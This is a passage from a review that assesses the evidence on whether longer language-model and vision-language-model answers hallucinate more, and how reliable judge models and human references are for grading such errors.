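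Still, all but the two smallest models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately. The prompt specified the five facts, so the models could not choose the ones they were surest of. Running out of reliable facts therefore can't explain their lower accuracy on combined questions, and something about producing several facts in one answer must also lower accuracy, at least in small models. The effect is limited, since 73% to 78% of the facts were graded the same, right or wrong, in both versions.

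### Does the text already written make the next claim harder?

A long answer could also become less accurate because the model has more text to take into account at each step. Zhao and colleagues tested this by asking for biographies in two sections and checking only the second, which was always about 200 words on the person's career. The first section, on the person's early life or personal life, varied from about 100 to 500 words.

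The career section was about as accurate after a long first section as after a short one. Its precision was 92.5% after 100 words on early life and 92.3% after about 400. When the first section was about personal life, precision rose slightly, from 92.5% after about 150 words to 92.8% after about 450. This also counts against error propagation, because a longer first section would normally contain more false claims, yet the career section was not measurably less accurate.

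A few hundred words is short by current standards, so the experiment provides little evidence about long reports or conversations. It also involved no images. A multimodal model has to keep using the image as its answer grows, and several research groups have suggested that the image gradually loses influence. *NoLan* (2026) compares a model's predictions for each word with and without the image. The two sets of predictions become more alike further into the answer, though not at every position.

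*NoLan* treats this similarity as a sign of likely hallucination, but the evidence is only indirect, because later words may simply be easier to predict from the text before them. After "a green steel", for example, a model can predict "arch" with little information from the photo, and the word is still correct if the bridge is an arch.

### Running out of reliable facts

Zhao and colleagues favor an explanation they call "facts exhaustion", in which a model uses its most reliable facts first. If the answer has to be longer, the model moves on to less reliable ones, and eventually to guesses.

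The test kept each answer at about 400 words and varied how many topics it covered. In the single-topic version, GPT-4o wrote 400 words about a person's early life and, in a separate answer, 400 words about their career. In the two-topic version, both answers had 200 words on early life and 200 on career, with the order reversed in the second. The total number of words on each topic was therefore the same in both versions. But in the two-topic version, the model never had to write more than 200 words on a topic in one answer, and it could use the same facts in both answers.

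Two-topic answers were more accurate than one-topic answers for all three pairs of topics, by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. For early life and career, precision was 88.3% with two topics and 86.0% with one. For early life and personal life, it was 85.4% and 82.5%, both well below the 90.5% for ordinary 500-word biographies. That would make sense if the model has few facts about most people's childhoods. One 400-word answer about the early life of the actor Doug Sheehan soon turned to the "vibrant and culturally rich environment" of Southern California.

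This is good evidence that the amount a model writes about one topic affects its accuracy, even when the total length of the answer doesn't increase. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside the model, because the study didn't measure which facts GPT-4o could recall reliably. A more direct test would be to ask the model about each fact separately, then check whether the errors in the long biography mainly involve facts it couldn't give.

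In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o wrote in a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in February 2010. In the 200-word version, it gave 2009, which was wrong. They present the 2009 claim as the kind of unreliable detail that longer answers add. But the model had given a different date in the shorter version, so it had not simply run out of facts about the appointment.

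BAFE may also exaggerate the decline. It disagreed with human raters on about one claim in nine, which matters when the whole drop is only four percentage points. Its mistakes may be more common in longer biographies, which would make the comparison unfair. Longer biographies probably contain more obscure details and more vague filler about someone's childhood, and such claims are harder to confirm with one Wikipedia page and one search, even when they are true.

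The experiments with altered openings, two-section biographies and different numbers of topics all used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers repeated only the correlation test on other models. The theory predicts that models with more stored knowledge should be able to write more about the same person before their accuracy drops, but this is not an experimental result. The requested length also forced the model to continue when it might otherwise have stopped.

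The experiments also don't settle whether length by itself causes errors. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports a small text-only test in which the model answered from supplied documents. Concise answers seemed more faithful than detailed ones, but after a statistical adjustment for length, the detailed answers seemed more faithful.

### Running out of things to describe

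A similar explanation exists for descriptions of images. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, studied three older models: LLaVA v1.5 7B, Qwen VL Chat and MiniGPT-4. For each object in a description, they calculated:

Position score = position of the object in the answer ÷ length of the answer

In descriptions of 500 photos of everyday scenes, objects that were not in the picture tended to appear later than real ones. Each object's score was its relative position in the text, so an object mentioned at word 80 of a 100-word description scored 0.8. Earlier researchers had reported the same pattern and attributed it to growing uncertainty as the text gets longer.

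Length alone does not explain where the errors fall, because the picture and the prompt also affect their position. Zheng and colleagues cropped 50 of the photos to the central third, which left fewer objects to describe. Separately, they added two sentences about the picture to the prompt and asked for other details, so that the model had fewer obvious objects left to mention. Both changes made false objects appear earlier in the answer.

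Prompt length alone might have caused the shift, so the researchers also compared four-sentence prompts with zero, one or two sentences describing the picture. The more description the prompt contained, the earlier the false objects appeared. This supports the idea that errors begin once the model has mentioned what it can recognise. However, the position score is relative to the description's length, so it can also fall if the description gets longer and the false object stays at the same word.

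Zheng and colleagues argue that two pressures lead the model to invent objects at that point. They call them coherence and completeness.

Coherence means that the description should fit what the model has already written without repeating it. The researchers think this places conflicting demands on the model's attention, which is the weight it gives to each part of its input, including areas of the picture, as it produces each word. To stay consistent, the model has to attend to the areas it has described, but to avoid repetition it has to find new ones. Its attention usually concentrated on the right area when it named a real object, but was scattered across the picture when it named a false one. Two false objects in the same description also had more similar attention maps than two real ones.

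Scattered attention is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show that the pressure to be coherent caused the error. A model's attention can't focus on an object that isn't in the image, whatever led the model to name it.

Completeness means that a description should seem thorough and finish its sentences. For example, when LLaVA described a photo of a marina, it wrote a paragraph about the boats and then began another with "In addition to the boats, there are". It continued with a few people enjoying the view, who were not in the photo. Those opening words had to be followed by something other than boats, and people are a likely sight at a marina.

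The invented objects also recurred. Zheng and colleagues gave the models five different prompts for each photo, and on average only about 30% of the false objects appeared in just one of the five replies. Errors that built up at random as the text grew longer would vary more, so these seem to depend on what the model associates with the scene.

### Predicting the errors and suppressing them

If the explanation is right, the objects a model will invent should be predictable. Zheng and colleagues built a system called HalTrapper to predict them using two signals.

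HalTrapper gets its first signal by forcing the model to continue. When the model has finished its description, HalTrapper adds the words "There is also", so the model has to name another object. By then it has usually mentioned the objects it can recognise, so the new one is likely to be invented. HalTrapper compares the attention map for this new object with the maps for the objects in the description, and flags the described objects whose maps are similar.

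The other signal comes from the model's associations. HalTrapper prompts the model for what might lie just outside the picture in each of eight directions, and why. It flags objects that often appear in the model's outputs as guesses but aren't mentioned as visible in the reasons for those guesses.

The table shows how well each signal separates false objects from real ones. The score is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen false object looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so 50 is no better than guessing. For comparison, the second column gives the score when the only signal is the object's position in the description.

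| Model | Position | Similar attention | Imagined outside the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA v1.5 7B | 70.7 | 82.3 | 77.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 70.5 | 76.6 | 60.5 |
| Qwen VL Chat | 71.1 | 76.2 | 81.3 |

Attention was a better guide than position for all three models. The imagined objects worked well for two, but did worse than position for MiniGPT-4, which the paper attributes to the model's limited ability to follow instructions. Position is still a fairly good guide, so knowing only how late an object appears helps you judge whether to believe it.

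HalTrapper then tries to keep the flagged objects out of a new description. At each step it scores the possible next words twice, once normally and once with a list of the flagged objects inserted next to the image. The list makes those objects more likely the second time. HalTrapper doubles the normal scores and subtracts the second set, so words that the list boosted become less likely.

The share of LLaVA's descriptions that contained a false object fell from 52.2% to 41.6%. The share of named objects that were false fell from 14.6% to 11.9%, while the descriptions stayed almost the same length and still mentioned about 80% of the real objects. The starting rate of 52.2% is much higher than the 22% in the experiment that cut captions short, probably because the descriptions here were longer. The newer Qwen2 VL improved less on another benchmark, where the share of its descriptions with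 a hallucination fell from 50.3% to 46.1%.

These results partly support the explanation. The two signals identify many of the errors, and suppressing the flagged objects removes some of them without shortening the text. But about four fifths of LLaVA's faulty descriptions remained faulty. A signal can also predict errors without explaining them, as an object's position does. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they focused mainly on invented objects, mostly in image descriptions. In a small additional test, GPT-4o scored LLaVA's descriptions of 50 photos for errors of all kinds, including wrong colours, numbers and positions. HalTrapper raised the average score only from 6.06 to 6.12 out of 10. The researchers did not measure how often the models got facts about the world wrong.

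### Vague endings

A newer experiment suggests that captions do not simply get worse towards the end. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 198 photos that people had described in detail. A judge model compared each fact in the human description with the model's caption. The researchers then split each caption into quarters and sorted its sentences by whether they supported a fact in the human description, contradicted one without supporting any other, or did neither.

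The first three columns of figures below are averages calculated from each model's published results. The last column leaves out the sentences that matched nothing and shows how many of the others contradicted the human description.

| Part of the caption | Supported | Contradicted | Neither | Contradicted, of those that matched a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 53% | 37% | 10% | 41% |
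| Second quarter | 45% | 47% | 7% | 51% |
| Third quarter | 43% | 47% | 10% | 52% |
| Last quarter | 33% | 39% | 28% | 54% |

Contradictions were most common in the middle of the answers, where the models added finer details. In the last quarter, the models wrote more sentences that matched nothing in the human description, such as remarks about a calm atmosphere. Three of the six models had fewer contradictions at the end than at the beginning. The rise in unmatched sentences also appears in more recent models, at 13 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

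This doesn't contradict Zheng and colleagues' finding that false objects come late, because they counted objects, and a sentence about a calm atmosphere names none. As the last column shows, statements that could be compared with the human description were no more reliable at the end. Most of the increase came after the first quarter, much as GPT-4o's biographies became less accurate after the first sentence.

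The percentages need careful interpretation because the judge compared the captions with a human description, not with the photo. A mistake in that description could make a correct sentence look false. The "neither" group also includes correct details that the description left out, and a long caption may well reach such details near the end, so some of the apparent vagueness could be accurate description.

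### Facts and objects

Zhao, Zheng and their respective colleagues give similar explanations. In both, the model starts with its most reliable material, which is stored facts in a biography and recognisable objects in a description, and continues after that material runs out. Zheng and colleagues add that the model continues because the text so far seems to call for more. In the biographies, it continued because of the requested length.

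Under either explanation, the model may still be able to tell correct details from false ones. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which LLaVA described a living room with a dining table and a potted plant on the floor. The picture contained neither, and when the researchers asked the same model about each object, it answered "no". They checked 100 such short questions by hand and found that the model's "no" answers were right 94% of the time for the presence of objects and about 80% of the time for attributes and positions. So a model can add a false detail to a long description and then reject it when asked directly, much as GPT-4o gave a better date for the judge's appointment in the shorter biography.

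An answer about a photo of a bridge draws on both facts about the bridge and objects visible in the photo. A short answer may need only the name, the colour and the opening year. A 500-word answer might also cover the builder and the opening ceremony, about which the model has few reliable facts, or boats and pedestrians that it can't clearly see. If both explanations hold, accuracy should fall sooner for an obscure bridge than for a famous one, and sooner for a close-up than for a wide view. These experiments tested facts and objects separately, so they can't show whether a model that runs short of one invents more of the other.

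## Whether length itself is the cause

Longer answers can contain more errors without length being the cause. If a user asks a model "Is this bridge green?" and then "What can you tell me about this bridge?", the second answer will be longer and more likely to contain an error because the question is broader. An unfamiliar subject could also make an answer both longer and less accurate. A model that has learned the year the bridge opened can simply give it, while one that hasn't may write three sentences that include a guess. HalluHard found that models often give false answers about obscure things. Training and the wording of the prompt can also change length and accuracy together.

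### A strong link in chest X-rays

Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, asked six models three questions about each of 856 chest X-rays, which produced 15,408 answers. One question asked for a description of everything visible, and another asked for possible diagnoses. The third, the targeted question, asked whether the image showed one particular finding, such as fluid around the lungs. A program compared each answer with labels taken from the radiologists' reports and counted both invented and missing findings as hallucinations.

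Hallucinated answers averaged 1,297 characters and clean ones 402. Wang and Li measure the link between length and hallucination with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer is longer than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. If the hallucinated answers have 300, 900 and 1,500 characters and the clean ones 200 and 400, the hallucinated answer is longer in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 means that length distinguishes hallucinated answers from clean ones no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 means that every hallucinated answer is longer than every clean one.

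Across all the answers, length predicted hallucination with an AUC of 0.78. A rule that flags every answer above 745 characters would catch 69% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flag 11% of the clean ones. Such a rule could help a hospital decide which answers a doctor should check first, but these results don't show that shortening the answers would make them accurate.

An invented example shows how such a number can arise when length has no effect. A model answers 100 targeted questions in 300 characters each and gets 30 wrong. It also writes 100 descriptions of 1,500 characters each, and 90 contain an error. Within each group all the answers are equally long, so length can't predict which ones contain errors. But when the groups are combined, the hallucinated answers average 1,200 characters, the clean ones average 450, and the AUC is 0.81, all close to the real figures.

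The real answers also differed sharply by question. The table gives the average length and the hallucination rate for the five models that write free text:

| Model | Targeted question | Description | Possible diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 187 characters, 20.8% | 1,229 characters, 95.7% | 1,834 characters, 97.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 339 characters, 29.8% | 2,084 characters, 86.9% | 2,752 characters, 96.5% |
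| InternVL2 | 367 characters, 33.9% | 1,609 characters, 97.2% | 1,399 characters, 98.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 396 characters, 20.9% | 1,384 characters, 81.7% | 1,897 characters, 98.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 207 characters, 65.0% | 1,271 characters, 83.2% | 1,499 characters, 98.8% |

A description can be wrong about any of the twelve findings the program checked for, while a targeted answer covers only one. Gemini 3 Flash made mistakes on 20.8% of targeted questions. If it made mistakes independently at that rate on each of the twelve findings, 94% of its descriptions would contain at least one. The actual figure was 95.7%. The calculation is rough because most of the targeted questions were about findings that were present, but it shows that the breadth of the question could account for nearly all of the difference between the error rates for descriptions and targeted answers.

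Wang and Li checked for this by calculating the AUC separately for each type of question. For targeted questions it was 0.45, which means hallucinated answers were slightly more often shorter than answers without hallucinations. Differences between models probably contributed, because Qwen2-VL wrote about half as much as LLaVA-NeXT on these questions and had three times its hallucination rate.

The AUC was 0.65 for descriptions and 0.79 for diagnoses. The higher figure may not be better evidence that length matters, because both figures pool all six models, and one of them, BiomedCLIP, outputs a list of matching labels about 128 characters long instead of prose. By the published rates, BiomedCLIP supplied two thirds of all the clean answers to the diagnosis question. If its answers were always shorter than the other models' and length made no difference otherwise, the AUC for diagnoses would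 still be about 0.77.

The AUCs for single models, which reach 0.91 for InternVL2, have the opposite problem because they pool the three types of question. Wang and Li don't report an AUC with both the model and the question fixed. When they held the number of abnormal findings in the X-ray fixed, the AUC stayed between 0.77 and 0.80, so more complicated images don't explain the link.

They also found that adding the question type, the model's stated confidence and the image's complexity to a prediction based on length raised its AUC only from 0.84 to 0.86. They conclude that length captures most of the predictable risk. That is fair as a claim about prediction, but an answer's length largely indicates which question was asked, so the question type would add little even if it were the real cause of the hallucinations.

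### Wordy answers to trivia questions

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found a similar link in short, text-only answers from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The study compared methods that try to detect hallucinations without looking anything up. Semantic entropy, one of the best known, has the model answer a question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Perplexity measures how improbable the words in an answer were under the model's own predictions. Eigenscore compares the model's internal representations of several answers. The table gives each method's AUC, averaged over three sets of questions.

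| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length of several answers to the same question | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Eigenscore | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Counting the words in an answer detected hallucinations nearly as well as methods that take far more computation, and sometimes better. This reflects badly on those methods, but it doesn't show why wrong answers are longer.

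The study suggests two reasons for the link between length and error. A model that has given a wrong answer may add context to keep the text coherent, and early mistakes may lead to further ones. Zhao and colleagues found little sign that mistakes led to more mistakes when they planted errors in GPT-4o's biographies. A simpler explanation is that hard questions lead models to write longer answers and make more mistakes.

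The first two rows of the table give some support to this. For both models, the average length of several attempts at the same question was a better guide to an answer's errors than the answer's own length. If an answer's own length caused its errors, it should be the best guide to them, so the result suggests that part of the link between length and errors comes from the question. Averaging also removes random variation, which could itself make the average a better guide, so the evidence is only suggestive.

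Grading rules can also create a link between length and hallucination. In one study, the judge model's labels treated refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I don't have reliable information about that" is much longer than a direct answer such as "Paris". The study also tested labels based on ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual ROUGE threshold, so they counted as hallucinations whether or not they were true. Even with a better checker, false alarms can accumulate over a long answer.

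### More words, fewer flagged answers

One result seems to point the opposite way. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, needed examples of long hallucinated answers to train a detector, so they gave three text-only models prompts from LongFact. When they added a request for a set length and structure, the share of answers labelled as hallucinated collapsed for two of the models:

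| Model | Original prompt | About 180 words on 3 aspects | About 750 words on 10 aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 83.6% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.8% | 14.8% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base model) | 92.9% | 90.4% | 91.2% |

The last column comes from their published counts. On its face, the table shows that two of the models became more accurate as they wrote more.

The labels can't support that reading. GPT-5 mini judged each answer as a whole, from its own stored knowledge, with no reference answer and no search. The researchers had flagged answers checked a second time and discarded those found correct. If a 750-word answer makes 100 claims and only 3.6% of such answers contain an error, about one claim in 2,700 is false, unless nearly all the errors fall in a few answers. GPT-4o got about one claim in 32 wrong when Zhao and colleagues asked it for 500 words on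 subjects from the same LongFact collection. An open model from 2024 is unlikely to have been over 80 times more accurate. GPT-5 mini probably passed many answers that were broadly right but contained false details.

The request also changed more than the length, since it asked for numbered aspects with four or five sentences on each. Fujikawa and Sato don't report how long the answers to the original prompt were, and they warn that the two sets of rates aren't comparable, because asking for length also changed the factual content.

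The two longer prompts are easier to compare with each other, but the second mainly requires breadth, with about 75 words per aspect compared with 60 in the first. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more accurate when it spread the same number of words over two topics instead of one, so the second prompt's extra length may have reduced accuracy less than 750 words on a single aspect would have.

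The result does show that the prompt can change a hallucination rate by 60 or 70 points. If a study compares long and short answers to differently worded prompts, any difference it finds may come from the wording rather than the length.

### Do longer image descriptions hallucinate more?

Zhao and colleagues cite *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) as finding that longer image descriptions do not lead to more hallucinations. The paper supports a narrower claim about where false objects appear in a description, measured as a fraction of its length. They clustered near the end in long descriptions, and also in short ones written by other models.

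Zhou and colleagues' data show where false objects appear in a description, not how many there are. A ten-word caption with one false object in its last words and a hundred-word description with five in its last sentence would both show false objects clustering at the end. The researchers conclude that joining several short descriptions may not produce a better long one, which is reasonable, since each piece could end with its own false object. But the position data can't show whether longer descriptions contain a larger share of false objects.

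### When brevity causes the error

A short answer can be wrong because it is short. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 17 models with text-only questions drawn from satirical articles. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. No country had such a plan, so a good reply has to reject the premise.

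Some system prompts simply told the model to answer questions, and others told it to answer briefly or in a few words. When told to be brief, 11 of the 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did significantly worse at resisting false claims, by up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave too little room for the explanation needed to reject a false claim.

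The same could happen with a photo. If a user asks when the "wooden" bridge in it opened, a model limited to a few words might reply "1931" and have no room to add that the bridge is steel.

Of the 876 questions, about 446 came with a brief prompt and 430 with a neutral one, so the two groups seem to have contained different questions. If the questions with the brief prompt happened to be harder, brevity would look worse than it is. Six models showed no significant difference between the groups, so a large gap in difficulty is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

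Lack of room to correct a false premise is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. In one of the paper's examples, the misled model gives a long, elaborate answer that includes a secret agreement between the French and Italian leaders and a code name for the plan. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) argues that routine task requests also suppress corrections. One of its test prompts is "Explain why GPT-4's parameter count reached 10 trillion", which leaves room to dispute the figure. A model may go along with a false premise at any answer length because it is doing the task as set.

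Phare's result is compatible with the finding that longer biographies are less accurate, because Phare tests whether an answer rejects one central falsehood, while factual precision covers every claim. A longer reply about the "wooden" bridge could correct the user and still get the designer wrong.

### What training adds

Training affects how much a model writes and how often it guesses, so the two can rise together even if neither causes the other. Developers often train multimodal models to describe images using detailed captions that another model wrote. Such a caption might mention the date on a plaque too small for the trained model's image encoder to read. The model can then learn to include dates in its descriptions even when it can't read them. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen et al., 2023) blames detailed synthetic captions for teaching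 models to state what they cannot see.

Zhou and colleagues note that if grass and sky usually appear together in the training data, a model may mention both when the picture shows only grass. A longer description gives such associations more chances to cause errors. Wang and Li suggest a similar reason why models often reported disease in normal X-rays, which is that the training data contained too many abnormal cases.

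Most assistants are also trained on preferences, which rewards answers that people or judge models prefer. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judge models favour longer answers. A reward based on such judgments would encourage extra detail whether or not it was true, and the judge might miss a wrong date in a fluent paragraph. This is a plausible cause of overlong answers, but the experiments described here don't isolate it. A direct test would train the same model with and without a correction for the judge's bias toward longer answers, then compare the factual precision of the two versions.

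Fujikawa and Sato's results hint at how much instruction training matters. The two models that changed so much had received it, while the base model, which had not, hardly changed. But the models also differ in size and developer, and Fujikawa and Sato call their interpretation provisional.

The intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers make its output longer but can reduce errors. Pixtral Large, for example, made fewer errors when Venhoff and colleagues asked it to reason step by step. The content of the extra text also matters. In an experiment by Min, Kim and colleagues, a distinctive visual clue helped much more than another general description.

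A reasoning model's final answer can also be longer than another model's without being less accurate. GPT-5.1, which Wang and Li describe as a reasoning model, wrote 70% more than Gemini 3 Flash when describing X-rays, yet fewer of its descriptions contained a hallucination (86.9% against 95.7%). Wang and Li suggest that GPT-5.1's text may carry more information per word, but they didn't test this. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the lower rate to reasoning.

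### Changing only the length

Isolating the effect of length requires putting the same question to the same model and changing only the length requested. An early image experiment came close. *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gave the model mPLUG-Owl the prompt "Describe this image" and raised the maximum length of its answer:

| Maximum length | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
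|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 33.1% | 35.7% | 35.9% | 37.0% |

The question and the model stayed the same, so neither can explain the rise. But the rise is small, and two thirds of it came with the first doubling of the limit, perhaps because many descriptions ended before they reached the higher limits. A maximum length also differs from a request for a short answer, because it cuts off a description that the model began as a long one, whereas a model asked for 50 words can select the best content for that length.

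Zhao and colleagues' experiment is the best controlled of those described here, because they changed only the number of words they asked for. This rules out the main alternative explanations for the drop of one to four percentage points in GPT-4o's factual precision, which are harder questions, less familiar people and differences in training. The drop could still reflect stricter checking of obscure details.

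So asking for more length lowers accuracy, at least for that model on those tasks, but the effect is far smaller than the raw gap between long and short answers in HalluCXR suggests. It also seems to depend on what the added words say. Accuracy fell when the model had to find more to say about the same topic, but GPT-4o's career sections stayed accurate after a long section on another topic. Repeating a true sentence also makes an answer longer without making it less accurate.

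Neither controlled experiment used questions that need both an image and outside knowledge. A suitable test would show a model the same photo of the Marrowick Bridge and ask for 50, 150 and 500 words about it. Graders would check each claim against the facts about the pictured bridge and record separately whether the model had recognised it. If the model mistook it for the Pellan Bridge at every length, the resulting false claims would be due to that mistake. If it named the bridge correctly each time and its claims still became less accurate as the answers got longer, the requested length would be the likely cause.

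## How far judge models and references can be trusted

In practice, a judge model would do most of the grading in a test like that one. Judge models make mistakes, and so do the people who write the facts they check answers against. These mistakes do the most damage when they affect some answers more than others, because a comparison between models, or between short and long answers, can come out wrong.

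### Errors in the reference

A reference covers only what its writers thought of. For *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), the software engineering researcher Martin Monperrus used his own life to get a reference without mistakes. He asked 29 language models for his biography, marked the false statements himself, and gave judge models a combined list of them. The judges had to find which listed errors each biography contained. Gemini 3 Pro got an F1 of 0.93 and GPT-4o mini 0.29. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's flags that are right and the share of the real errors that it flags. But Monperrus had compiled the list from the same biographies. If another model invented a new award for him, even a perfect judge would miss it, because the award would not be on the list.

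Claims that no available source can settle may be common. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, took 1,913 claims from text-only answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators checked each claim against up to ten web pages from vetted sites. They found 13.1% of the claims false and could not settle 29.2%. Another 9.1% were opinions or other statements that can't be true or false. The hallucination rate depends on which claims are counted. It is 13% of all claims, 21% of the claims the annotators could settle, or 47% if unsettled claims count as hallucinations and opinions and similar statements are excluded.

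People also disagree about which statements can be checked. In *VISTA* (2025), annotators relabelled existing sets of conversations with AI assistants and changed the original label in 26.4% of the turns. In most of those turns, the original annotators had treated a statement as verifiable and the *VISTA* annotators called it unverifiable.

The same annotators agreed better on how to split answers into claims, with an average F1 of 0.86 between pairs of people, partly because they all edited the same machine-made list. Programs that start from scratch differ more. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) ran several splitting methods on the same biographies and got different numbers of claims and different FActScores.

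Finer splitting isn't always better. RefChecker, which reduces every claim to a subject, a relation and an object, did well on biographies in *TriQua* (2026) but much worse on the more complex answers of LongFact. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when splitting is too coarse, a checker may accept a statement with several parts after finding evidence for only some of them. For example, "It opened in 1931 and is 480 metres long" could pass because a web page confirms the year. The right level also depends on the checker, since *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that the same change in splitting does not help all checkers equally.

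Even a finished benchmark contains wrong and ambiguous labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) draws 1,749 items from 14 text-only benchmarks. Each item has a document, a statement and a human label for whether the document supports the statement. Four models judged every item, and the researchers inspected the 344 items where a model had disagreed with the label and three judge models had accepted its reasoning. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all items) and 159 ambiguous items (9.1%). One ambiguous label depends on whether the reader knows that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

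Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of fact-checkers. MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth out of nine. The cleaning may have favoured large general models, since the researchers looked for mistakes only where at least one of four such models had disagreed with the label. Any mistake that all four models shared with the human annotators remains in the data.

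### When people are the standard

Researchers validate judge models against people, but people can be a poor standard on hard material. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check AI-written research reports in fields where they had published. The researchers had hidden test claims among the others and altered most of them to contain an error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four in five of these claims were false, so rejecting every one would have scored about 80%.

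The specialists did much better as reviewers. When an AI fact-checker's verdict differed from the current label, the fact-checker had to present evidence, and a specialist decided which was better supported. After four rounds with increasingly capable fact-checkers, accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9%.

Seeing a model's verdict can also bias human labellers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge model to decide whether titles recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. The human labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreeing. Agreement figures collected this way may make the judge look more reliable than it is.

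A judge's apparent quality also depends on whose labels it is compared with. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled, then each labelled a different set of claims. The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with 82.4% of the first annotator's labels and 94.1% of the second's, so a study with only one annotator could have reported either figure. The difference in claims may explain part of the gap, but GPT-5.2 also flagged 12 claims that the first annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a rule against overstatement more strictly.

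*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates three causes of labelling errors: ambiguous claims, annotators who know less than others, and individual annotators who are tired and inconsistent. Adding annotators should help with the last two, but it can't make an ambiguous claim clear. Asking annotators to say when they are unsure helps find ambiguous claims. For 56% of the claims in *VeriTrail* (2025), no annotator expressed doubt. Agreement on those claims was 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was lower on the others.

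### Does the rest of the answer sway the judge?

A false claim might look more believable in a fluent, confident answer than on its own. In the closest test of this, Niwa and colleagues gave six models a claim with the passage needed to check it, then added the original question and the full answer. They told the models to use the added text only to work out what the claim referred to.

When shown the full answer, four fairly small open models largely stopped checking the claims. LLM-jp-4, for example, had labelled 54% of the claims as supported, close to the true share, but labelled 93% as supported once it was shown the full answer. The two commercial models were affected much less. GPT-5.1's score fell from 0.776 to 0.714 and Sonnet 5's from 0.761 to 0.750, where 1 is perfect.

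This experiment didn't vary the length or the tone of the answers, so it can't show that judges favour long or confident ones. A small check by ul Islam and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on longer answers. Their judge correctly assessed 92% of the facts in single short answers and 94% in answers to five questions at once, though an answer with five facts is still short by current standards.

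With a full web page as evidence, the same six models were all less accurate on the claims that mattered most, those that directly answered the question, than on supplementary claims. The gap ranged from 4 to 12 percentage points. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy was only 67% on direct answers, compared with 77% on supplementary claims. Supplementary claims outnumber direct answers by about 2.5 to 1, so average accuracy mostly reflects the easier group.

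Judge models have trouble finding the errors in long image descriptions. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro describe 1,000 images, in just over 200 words on average, and paid annotators to correct the mistakes. Other models then had to mark the exact words that were wrong. The best, Qwen3.5-397B, reached an F1 of 0.13. The test is strict because a model loses credit for marking the wrong words in the right sentence.

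The researchers also planted errors in the corrected descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.66 on these and 0.12 on real errors. Models that did well on planted errors also tended to do well on real ones, so planted errors can help researchers choose a judge. But a judge validated only on planted errors will probably miss far more real ones than expected from its score.

### The FACTS Multimodal judge

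Cheng and colleagues compared their judge's Coverage and No-Contradiction verdicts with human ones. For Coverage, people marked whether each essential fact in the rubric was present in the reply. The Spearman correlation between the judge's percentages and the human ones was 0.64, where 1 would mean that both put the replies in the same order. Cheng and colleagues call this "a high degree of reliability", which seems too strong. After they converted the percentages into passes and fails at the 50% threshold, the macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails) was 72.3.

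For No-Contradiction, people went through each reply sentence by sentence, and the judge's macro F1 was 78.2. The published figures imply that about 28% of the validation replies contained a contradiction. Scaled to 1,000 replies, they look like this:

| | Judge flagged a contradiction | Judge found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found a contradiction | 220 | 61 | 281 |
| People found none | 127 | 592 | 719 |

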